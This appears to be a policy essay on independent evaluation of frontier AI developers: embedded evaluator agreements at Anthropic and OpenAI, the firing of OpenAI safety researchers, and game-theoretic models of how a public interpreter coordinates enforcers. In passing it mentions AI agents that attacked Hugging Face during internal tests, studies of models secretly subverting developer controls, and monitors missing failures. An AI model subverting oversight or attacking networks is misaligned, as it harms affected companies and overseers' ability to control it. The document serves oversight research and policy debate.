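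According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally protected communications or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

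Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share them when the issue is important enough. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This barrier helps protect secrets, but it does not reduce METR's interest as an organisation in being invited back.

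These terms come close to the letter's conditions on access and publication. The main exception is architecture, which evaluators could have examined under the letter's conditions. But the terms apply only to METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In the second tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has held early talks with Hugging Face.

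Publicity may have improved the terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to CNA's report, a person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits. It is more awkward for a company to refuse an evaluator's conditions when the evaluator has stated them publicly before signing.

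Gyges argues that METR still cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

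METR's record suggests that these ties do not prevent criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. METR promised another review if other changes in the public version affected its opinion. An evaluator with no power to punish a company can therefore still get it to reconsider its text.

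A later METR assessment shows why access to private documents matters. In its public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the report expressed less certainty. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was arguably true but misleading, and outsiders could not have discovered this from the public version alone. Brinsa complains, however, that readers got METR's verdict without the evidence behind it.

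### OpenAI's terms with four assessors

OpenAI took a month longer, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Transluce has described its terms, in most detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research has described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on social media. In the table, "subvert" means that a model secretly works against its developer's controls.

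| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI | Pre-approved researchers |
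| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR's assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Disputes | METR may criticise redactions publicly | Apollo may explain how limits affected its conclusions | Appeal to executives and a board committee; Transluce may publish refusals |

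Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including its raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers), and will review records of earlier training and test runs. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing internal tests. But OpenAI's board committee for safety and security will receive the unredacted report, which satisfies part of the letter's third condition.

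Apollo Research will send six people to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep a truthful employee's account from being published when Apollo cannot establish it independently.

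METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and learns from the rewards. Within agreed limits, METR chooses what to investigate, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. The two also have a preliminary agreement to test those monitors again. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

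Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its researchers will study the inner workings of models during training and look for faults. This work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps a developer repair its models would be a poor choice to judge whether the repairs worked.

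These agreements improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved what outside assessors published and offered all of them payment, which some declined. Its sample contracts treated an assessor's own work, and even the terms of the agreement, as confidential. A year later, Transluce accepts free computing, equipment and office space but no other payment, and both Transluce and Apollo may tell readers about their terms. Four months also allows a different kind of inspection from that of the Hugging Face investigators, who had only six days on site and so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

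Most of the criticism compares the agreements with Altman's pledge instead. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She said employees "help you find your blind spots", but that is hard if the company chooses whom an assessor meets.

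In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that they would get "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. Some limits are sensible. Each extra person with access raises the risk that secrets or model weights will leak, and Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR for a similar reason. A pilot also lets both sides find out which restrictions get in the way before they sign a longer agreement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

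The claim about standards is less convincing. The minimum conditions had been public for two months, and Anthropic had agreed to terms close to several of them a month earlier. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent assessment of a company's controls, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September promise. He welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements do not meet that promise, and the evidence supports him. It is still unclear whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is moving towards it slowly. The terms it offers in 2027 will be a better test than its current statements.

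### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October the company confirmed that they had left and said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported. The allegations included passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation. Early reports did not identify the information or the organisation, and the Wall Street Journal did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face inquiry, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

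The researchers gave their own account a week later, in statements reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that inquiry, wrote that the company told him orally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI told Balesni that he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. Balesni took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with such groups "could be next, without being told why".

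OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also promised to forgive mistakes made in good faith and said that contracts with outside assessors were almost ready.

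Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons not to, since describing a leak in detail can repeat it, and the company says it generally keeps employment matters private. A developer also has to be able to dismiss people who really do leak its secrets, or it will have another reason to keep evaluators out.

The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever side is right. If the person whose job was to talk to METR could lose that job over how he did it, and nobody explains where he went too far, a cautious colleague will tell evaluators less than the rules allow. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the researchers worried OpenAI's messages about the firings had chilled a culture of open disagreement. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Korbak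 had worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, but the November agreement gave METR less than it had asked for.

Clearer rules would help both sides. Some employees at least know from the approved list that they may talk to Apollo. An engineer outside the list who has seen something worrying has less assurance, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people within the company, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A developer could close this gap by promising in writing that staff may answer any question from an embedded evaluator, and by letting someone outside management review any dismissal that follows.

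### What would make evaluators more independent

Independent funding is the most familiar remedy. The AI Assurance Levels already require someone other than the company to pay for a third-level audit. If every frontier developer paid a compulsory fee into a common fund, no single developer could punish an evaluator by withdrawing funding. But however well funded they are, METR and Transluce depend on the developer for access and free computing. A common fund would therefore help most if evaluators were also guaranteed a period of access that the developer could not shorten in response to a harsh report.

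A third party could also assign the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Suppose five organisations are qualified and two of them are lenient. A developer that chooses freely can always pick a lenient one, while a random draw picks one 40% of the time. Developers would probably ask for a right to object, and even a limited right would raise that chance. If the third party draws three names, lets the developer strike one and then picks at random from the other two, it rises to 60%. The developer should therefore have to give a reason for objecting, such as a security risk or work for a competitor. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff covers reasons of this kind, but OpenAI decides whether they apply.

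Random assignment also has drawbacks. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and the best team for biological risks may be a poor choice for studying deception. Drawing at random within each specialty would avoid some bad matches but leave fewer candidates in each draw. Someone also has to decide which organisations are qualified, which a licensing body for verification organisations could do.

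The right to report one's own limits is cheaper, and Transluce and Apollo already have versions of it. It works because readers can draw conclusions from a refusal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that certain records reveal a serious problem. A developer would refuse to show them 90% of the time if they did, and 30% of the time if they did not, because they also contain trade secrets. Once an evaluator reports a refusal, the chance of a serious problem rises to

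(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

If the developer refused harmless requests 80% of the time as well, the same report would raise the chance only to 22%. Broad grounds for secrecy therefore weaken this right, even when the evaluator may publish every refusal. Mother Jones reported that the terms for Apollo let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property protection. These grounds could cover a great deal. The right also has little effect if nobody acts on what the evaluator discloses. A regulator could strengthen it by treating an unexplained refusal as a reason to demand the records itself.

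Insurance would give the job of assessing a developer's safeguards to a company that loses money when its assessment is wrong. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage if its safeguards are good, and a 3% chance if they are poor. The expected yearly loss is $10 million with good safeguards and $30 million with poor ones, so an insurer that mistook poor safeguards for good ones would charge about $20 million a year too little. Insurers would therefore have good reason to spend $1 million on a careful audit, and to offer a lower price to developers that improve. The developer still chooses and pays its insurer, but an insurer that is lenient to win the business will eventually lose money on claims.

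Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to estimate and small enough for an insurer to pay. Insurers have little history from which to estimate the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, and the losses from one incident could exceed everything they own, so they limit how much their policies pay. Suppose a disaster would cause $10 billion in damage but the policy pays at most $500 million. Reducing the yearly chance of that disaster from 3% to 1% would save society $200 million a year on average, but would save the insurer only $10 million. The largest developers could also carry the risk themselves unless the law required insurance.

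An insurer pays only for harm that the developer is liable for and that the policy covers. If a policy excluded damage from a "reckless" test, the insurer and the developer would each have a strong financial reason to interpret that word in its own favor after an incident, and they would need someone else to decide what it meant.

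## How does a single interpreter help many enforcers act together?

A judge can settle a dispute between an insurer and a developer over the word "reckless". A body with interpretive authority can also help parties that have no dispute with each other but must act together to punish a developer. Each party can use the body's public rulings to judge when the others are likely to act, even if the body has no power to punish anyone itself.

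Hadfield and Weingast modelled this effect in *What is Law?* (2011; final version 2012) to find out whether a community could have law without a state to enforce it. Most earlier models of merchants who shun a cheat assumed that everyone recognises cheating when they see it, but this model does not.

### A seller and two buyers

A seller deals with two buyers, A and B, in every round. Each buyer pays a price P in advance for a good worth V, which costs the seller c to supply. Sometimes the seller gets a chance to cheat one of them, which saves it c. No court will order a refund, and a buyer can respond only by staying away in the next round.

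Cheating gains the seller c at once. Each buyer who then stays away for a round costs it a sale on which it would have earned P − c. The seller values next round's money at a fraction d of today's, so a boycott by one buyer costs it d(P − c). It will cheat anyway if

c > d(P − c), which is the same as c > dP/(1 + d).

A boycott by both buyers costs the seller twice as much. It deters cheating if

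c < 2d(P − c), which is the same as c < 2dP/(1 + 2d).

The buyers therefore need each other, and can succeed together, when

dP/(1 + d) < c < 2dP/(1 + 2d).

With a price of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, this range runs from 4.74 to 6.43. If cheating saves the seller 5.5, a one-round boycott costs it 4.05 when one buyer takes part and 8.1 when both do, so only the joint boycott deters it. Below the range, one buyer is enough, while above it even both buyers cannot deter the seller with a one-round boycott. The model leaves out longer boycotts, although a single buyer who stayed away for two rounds would cost the seller 7.7 in this example and could deter it alone. The model therefore fits best where enforcers cannot sustain a long boycott.

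To act together, the buyers must also agree on what counts as cheating. Each buyer privately judges what the seller owes it, and the others cannot reproduce that judgment. Most buyers might accept any delivery within ten days, while a manufacturer that keeps almost no stock might regard a week's delay as a breach. Honestly announcing each breach afterwards would not help much, because the seller needs to know in advance what will provoke a boycott in order to avoid it.

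Hadfield and Weingast add a third party that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. Historically, a merchants' guild or village elders could play this role. The third party cannot fine the seller or give the buyers orders. But everyone can consult its classifications, so when the seller wrongs A, B knows how the third party classifies the conduct and knows that A knows this too. The seller can also work out in advance which conduct would lose it both customers.

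### Starting a boycott and joining one

Even if a buyer knows when to act, it may prefer to keep buying, because a seller that sometimes cheats can still be worth dealing with. In the standards game between a regulator and a developer, by contrast, each side gains simply by matching the other.

Suppose the good is worth 15 to each buyer, and there is a 25% chance in each round that the seller can cheat that buyer. Without protection, a buyer earns an average of 0.75 × 15 − 10 = 1.25 a round, which it gives up by boycotting. Let r be the share of what the buyer privately regards as cheating that the third party also classifies as wrongful. If joint boycotts deter that share, the buyer gains 0.25 × 15 × r = 3.75r a round.

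If A has started a boycott, B loses 1.25 now by joining and gains 3.75r in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are together worth nine times the gain from a single round, or 33.75r. B should therefore join if r is at least 1.25/33.75, or about 4%.

A needs a higher r because it takes a larger risk. It stays away for two rounds, the first alone, and loses 1.25 + 0.9 × 1.25 = 2.375. It benefits only from the third round, and only if B joins. If A thinks B has a 50% chance of joining, r must be at least 16%.

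In general, let θ be the chance that the seller can cheat a given buyer in a round, and p the chance that B joins. The conditions are

- to join: r ≥ K(1 − d)/d
- to start: r ≥ K(1 − d²)/(pd²)

where K = [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV). K compares what a buyer earns in an unprotected round with what cheating costs it on average.

The thresholds of 4% and 16% are low because an unprotected buyer earns so little in the example that it loses almost nothing by boycotting. A third party that agreed with B only once in twenty cases would still be worth following. Other numbers give less encouraging results.

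| Chance of cheating each round | Discount factor | Match needed to join | Match needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.9 | 4% | 16% |
| 25% | 0.8 | 8% | 38% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 26% | More than 100% |

In the last row, A would not start a boycott even if the third party always agreed with it. When cheating is rare, a buyer earns more without protection (3.5 a round) and gains less from deterrence. This is a problem for rules against rare disasters. More harm from each breach would make a boycott more attractive, but only if the buyers themselves suffered it.

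### Why one missed punishment ends the cooperation

Now suppose the buyers have succeeded once and the seller has behaved well since. Then the seller cheats B, perhaps by mistake. A has no obvious reason to join a boycott, because A has lost nothing, the boycott would cost it 1.25, and nobody can undo the harm to B.

A joins the boycott to show the others that the classifications still serve its interests. B is never quite sure of this, because A's circumstances can change without anyone else noticing. If A keeps buying, B concludes that A has given up on the classifications, and B will not boycott again either because a lone boycott is useless. The seller draws the same conclusion and goes back to cheating whenever it can. If the classifications match A's judgment half the time, A would save 1.25 by skipping the boycott but lose future protection worth 16.9.

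Game theorists often solve this problem differently, by having players punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast reject this solution because they find it hard to explain why people would follow such a strategy, and because it would again require everyone to agree on when punishment was due.

The paper's solution makes cooperation fragile because the model treats every missed boycott as a withdrawal. Real enforcers may miss one for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of other suppliers or a misread ruling. Buyers could perhaps wait for several misses before giving up, but the paper does not prove that this arrangement would last. The seller's doubt about the buyers' commitment also weakens deterrence. If the seller thinks there is a 10% chance that each buyer has quietly given up, the highest value of c at which a joint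 boycott works falls from 6.43 to 6.18.

### A cloud provider and a large customer

The model applies to any potential wrongdoer whose potential victims can impose losses on it. For example, suppose a frontier developer rents computers from a cloud provider and sells its AI model to a group of hospitals. It has promised both that every new model will go through adequate outside testing. Cutting the tests short would save it $55 million. If one partner suspends its dealings for the next quarter, the developer loses $45 million, which it values at $40.5 million today. If both do, the loss is worth $81 million today.

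The developer stops after three weeks of testing and argues that a fourth week would only have repeated the earlier results. The cloud provider worries that the model could attack other companies from its network and considers three weeks inadequate. The hospitals care more about wrong answers about patients, and the provider cannot tell whether they also consider three weeks inadequate. If the provider alone suspends the developer, it loses a quarter's revenue and the developer still comes out $14.5 million ahead. So the provider waits, and the hospitals may be waiting for the same reason.

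Suppose a recognised body now rules publicly that three weeks are not enough. Each partner learns the ruling and knows that the other has seen it. Two confidential letters with the same content would work less well, because neither partner would know whether the other had received one.

The hospitals have a reason to join even if they don't care about the provider's network. If the body's rulings cover breaches that would harm patients, a developer that expects joint suspensions will avoid those breaches too.

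Real partners would find it harder to suspend a developer than the buyers in the model do. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it, so a suspension would reduce the value of their investment. A hospital may need months to switch to another AI model. The partners would also have to decide separately, since an explicit agreement to shun a company can break antitrust law. The model is helpful here because its buyers each read the ruling and act on it without making any agreement.

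### What the interpreter has to be like

The body has to rule on enough kinds of cases to offer something to every party whose help the punishment requires. If it ruled only on attacks from the provider's network, the hospitals would gain nothing by joining. Its rules also have to be general, since they cannot list every case.

But the body can ignore anyone whose help it doesn't need. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of two members of an elite who can deter the seller together, so the rules they follow could leave every wrong to a peasant unpunished. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, where the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe may have no dealings with the developer. Rules that rest on the cooperation of cloud providers and large customers could leave these people unprotected, unless governments or civil society groups had enough influence over the body to prevent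 it.

Stability matters more to the enforcers than to the developer. A developer needs to know which rules apply when it acts, but those rules could change the following year without harming it much. An enforcer bears the loss from a boycott now and gets the benefit over many later rounds. Suppose the body had a 20% chance each round of changing its approach so drastically that cooperation collapsed. In the first example, the match needed to join would rise from 4% to 13%, and the match needed to start from 16% to 68%. Frontier AI changes quickly, so a stable body would need principles that still apply to new technology. A principle such as "test the version that customers will use" is likely to last longer than a list of tests.

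Enforcers also know things the body doesn't. The manufacturer with no stock needs a chance to explain why a week's delay matters to it, and it will have more confidence in a body that listens. If the hearings are open, other parties can see how the same reasoning would apply to them.

Impersonal reasoning gives the same answer on the same facts whoever classifies them, so enforcers can predict most rulings without asking. If the answers depended on one official's instincts, enforcers would have to ask about every case and might have to reveal trade secrets. The interpreter also needs to have no stake in the result. Buyer A cannot offer its own private judgment as the common standard, even if A is honest, because Buyer B cannot predict it. A developer's partners face the same problem when the developer interprets its own safety plan.

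The interpreter must also have the final say. If two bodies issued conflicting rulings, enforcers could be divided about which to follow, even if each ruling was clear. Hadfield and Weingast think this helps explain why established legal systems usually have a single supreme court.

Some of these attributes are better supported than others. The proof assumes that the classification is public, free and stable, and shows that a joint boycott can then last. The need to cover both buyers follows directly from the model. Clear and unique rulings are enough for cooperation, but the proof does not show that cooperation would fail without them. The argument for open hearings is a conjecture. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) made the stronger claim that the model's result can be achieved "only if" the institution has features such as stability, openness, universality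 and clarity, but the earlier proof does not establish that every feature on their list is necessary.

Hadfield and Weingast also acknowledged that they did not yet know how to build legal order where none exists. Their model starts with a body that everyone can already consult and does not explain how the parties come to choose it.

### Where frontier AI does not fit

In the model, everyone can see what the seller does, whereas a frontier developer's partners see little of its internal testing. If the partners discover a share q of breaches, a joint boycott deters the developer when q × 2d(P − c) is greater than c. In the example where cheating saves 5.5, they have to discover at least 68% of breaches. An interpreter can rule on what a developer has to disclose, but it needs evaluators, incident reports and whistleblowers to supply the facts.

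The buyers also consult the classifications at no cost. If each had to spend 1 a round on following them from the time cooperation began, B would need a 30% match to join, instead of 4%. A ruling on frontier AI might require months of expert work and arrive after the developer had replaced the model. The body might also have to withhold some of its evidence to protect trade secrets or security. Outsiders would then find it harder to predict the next ruling, and much of the body's usefulness depends on their being able to do so.

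A third assumption is that no buyer complains about conduct that it privately considers acceptable. But a customer could threaten the developer with a complaint to get a discount, and a cloud provider that trains its own models could gain from a rival's suspension. The body could penalise baseless complaints, but this would also discourage some honest complainants who were unsure of their case.

With more than two enforcers, some may leave the work to others. Suppose a developer has ten large customers and any six could deter it by refusing to buy. Each would prefer to be among the four that keep buying. Hadfield and Weingast expect this problem to be milder than in most models of collective punishment, because a customer that fails to act still damages confidence in the arrangement. They left the proof to later work.

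### Delegation for coordination and for credibility

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed two different uses for a third party in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, two people have to meet in New York but cannot communicate. It hardly matters whether they choose Grand Central Station or the Empire State Building, as long as they choose the same one. Anyone they could both hear would solve the problem by naming a place. That person would need no authority over them, since neither would have a reason to go elsewhere.

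Schelling also described how people can make a threat more believable by handing it to someone else. A firm that is owed money might give in when a customer pleads for more time. A collection agency is less likely to give in because its incentives are different, so customers take its demands more seriously.

Independent central banks work in the second way. A government wants people to expect low inflation. But once employers and workers have agreed on wages, the government may be tempted to let prices rise, because this makes labour cheaper and encourages hiring. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises but employment does not. This is the same time inconsistency as on the flood plain. A government can reduce the problem by giving control of interest rates to central bankers who have a mandate to keep prices stable and whom ministers cannot easily dismiss.

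In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), a study of the European Union, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that the right kind of delegate depends on the reason for delegating. Someone who delegates to save time or to use another person's expertise wants a delegate who shares their aims and follows instructions. But if the purpose is to make a promise credible, the delegate must be able to refuse instructions, because otherwise the person who made the promise can still reverse it. Majone compared this more independent delegate to a trustee.

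A public ruling may be enough to get the hospitals and the cloud provider to act, because each is willing to act if the other does. A ruling does much less for a regulator that has threatened to ban a model but hesitates because public hospitals rely on it, since the regulator already knows that the developer broke the rule. A legislature could make the regulator's threat credible by giving the decision about the ban to officials who do not answer to the government of the day.

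One body might both coordinate voluntary enforcers and protect a promise, but these jobs can conflict. The body has to stay close enough to the enforcers' own judgments that they keep following it, yet protecting a promise requires it to hold firm when the parties who created the body want it to relent. If a powerful cloud provider objected to a ruling, standing firm would protect the body's credibility, but the body might lose an enforcer it could not replace.

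### Evidence from Athens and from budget rules

Ancient Athens is a useful test because it had courts but very little official enforcement. It had no public prosecutors, so private citizens brought most cases, and the winner of a private suit often had to collect the money himself. Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast applied the model to the city in *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015), arguing that Athens was stable and prosperous because its institutions made it widely known what the community would punish and gave ordinary citizens reasons to help with enforcement. Juries of at least 201 citizens, chosen by lot, heard cases in public. Athens also discouraged baseless accusations, a problem the model leaves out. In most public cases, an accuser who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay a heavy fine.

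The case shows that a large community can keep order with little central enforcement, but it is weaker evidence that the interpreter's attributes were the reason. Two of the three authors had created the model, and one city cannot show what would have happened under different courts. The juries voted without giving reasons, and historians disagree about how consistent their verdicts were. If the verdicts were hard to predict, Athens fits the model less well. The exclusion of women and slaves from the juries fits the model's less attractive prediction, that rules need to serve only the people whose help is needed to enforce them.

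Balanced-budget rules are a more modern case. Most American states have them, and after the European debt crisis most EU governments agreed to adopt similar rules in national law, partly in the hope that courts would enforce them. Kelemen and Teo (2014), in *Law, Focal Points, and Fiscal Discipline in the United States and the European Union*, argue that this hope was based on a misreading of the American experience, because courts do little to enforce the states' rules. In their account, clear rules work mainly by helping many separate investors recognise a breach and respond to it, for instance by demanding higher interest on the state's bonds.

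This supports the idea that a clear public standard can coordinate enforcers who never meet. It does less to explain why enforcers would accept a cost. An investor who asks a risky borrower for more interest is protecting its own money, whereas a cloud provider that suspends a developer gives up revenue. Deficits are also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI system. And states that adopt strict rules may have thriftier voters, who would have kept deficits low anyway.

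The euro area's history shows how a clear numerical limit can fail. Its members had agreed to keep deficits below 3% of national income. When France and Germany exceeded the limit, the member states' finance ministers had to decide whether to take the next step against them, and in November 2003 they suspended the proceedings. Many of those ministers could expect to need similar leniency one day, so they were not impartial. Investors did not enforce the limit either. For years they lent to Greece at rates close to Germany's, and they learned only in late 2009 that its deficit was several times larger than it had reported.

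## Which body could interpret the rules for frontier AI?

Frontier developers mostly judge their own compliance, whereas the finance ministers who let France and Germany off in 2003 were judging their peers. Under the American state laws and the White House Accord, each company writes its own safety plan and usually also decides whether its conduct fits the plan. A regulator or a court can overrule the company, but only after someone has noticed a problem and brought a case.

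Several other bodies could do this job.

| Candidate | Who appoints it | What binds developers | Who hears appeals | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own management | Its promises, and laws that refer to them | Nobody, short of a lawsuit | The developer |
| The EU's AI Office | The European Commission | The AI Act | The EU courts | The EU budget |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The founding companies | Not settled | Not settled | Probably the industry |
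| Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The Commerce Department licenses them, and the developer hires one | Federal law, if Congress passes it | Courts, for government orders | The developer |
| The US government's AI testing centre | The Commerce Department | Nothing compulsory | It makes no binding rulings | Congress |

The candidates can usefully be compared on four of the attributes Hadfield and Weingast look for in an interpreter: generality (covering enough kinds of conduct), stability, openness to outsiders and impersonality.

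### Developers judging themselves

In December 2026 the signatories of the Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. By that date each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its own board review its compliance. The announcement does not require the six companies to adopt the same standards, so each committee may apply different ones. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

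Speed is a strong reason to let developers interpret the rules. If an agent starts probing another company's network at night, someone has to decide within hours whether this breaks the safety plan, and only the developer's staff can do that. The plan can also cover everything the company does. But the company can rewrite the plan, it rarely publishes its reasoning, and the people who decide work for a business that may earn more if they allow the activity. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards.

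OpenAI has also asked for common standards. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A shared score could settle whether a model had reached a threshold, but somebody would still have to decide whether its safeguards were "sufficient".

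### The AI Office and the EU courts

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission. Its reading of the AI Act matters because the Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model, but the EU's courts can overrule that reading. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, and can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The judges may cancel, reduce or raise a fine. National courts that are unsure what the Act means can also ask the Court of Justice, whose answer applies throughout the EU. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that only this court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

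The EU already has a law on frontier AI and a recognised final interpreter for it. The United States has no comparable federal law.

The EU does fairly well on generality because the Act applies to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it trains its models. The main gap is the dispute over whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests. The law is also fairly stable because the Commission cannot amend it without the European Parliament and the member states, although all three have shown that they will postpone deadlines. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with a developer and hear its reply before imposing a fine. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk. However, much of the exchange before a decision is private, so outsiders learn little from a case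 that ends without a decision.

The Commission would find it harder than the courts to interpret the rules impersonally, because it has to consider how Washington would react. Judges are better insulated from such pressure, but courts are slow. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice did not give the final judgment until September 2024. A frontier developer would have replaced its model many times in those seven years.

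A Commission decision normally stays in force during an appeal, which reduces the harm from the delay. A hospital or cloud provider could act on the decision immediately, at the risk that judges later overturn it. American companies could also use it as a common signal, even though it would not bind them. They might hesitate to do so openly while their government treats European technology rules as an attack on American business.

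### What makes FINRA work

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. It gets most of its money from its members' fees.

US federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A firm that dislikes a ruling cannot resign without giving up that business, so FINRA can impose heavier penalties than a voluntary scheme could.

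The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, also supervises FINRA. It must approve most new FINRA rules, usually after public comment, and can change existing ones. A broker who disagrees with a penalty can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. This supervision makes it harder for large firms to use the rules against small ones or to agree on lenient rules for everyone.

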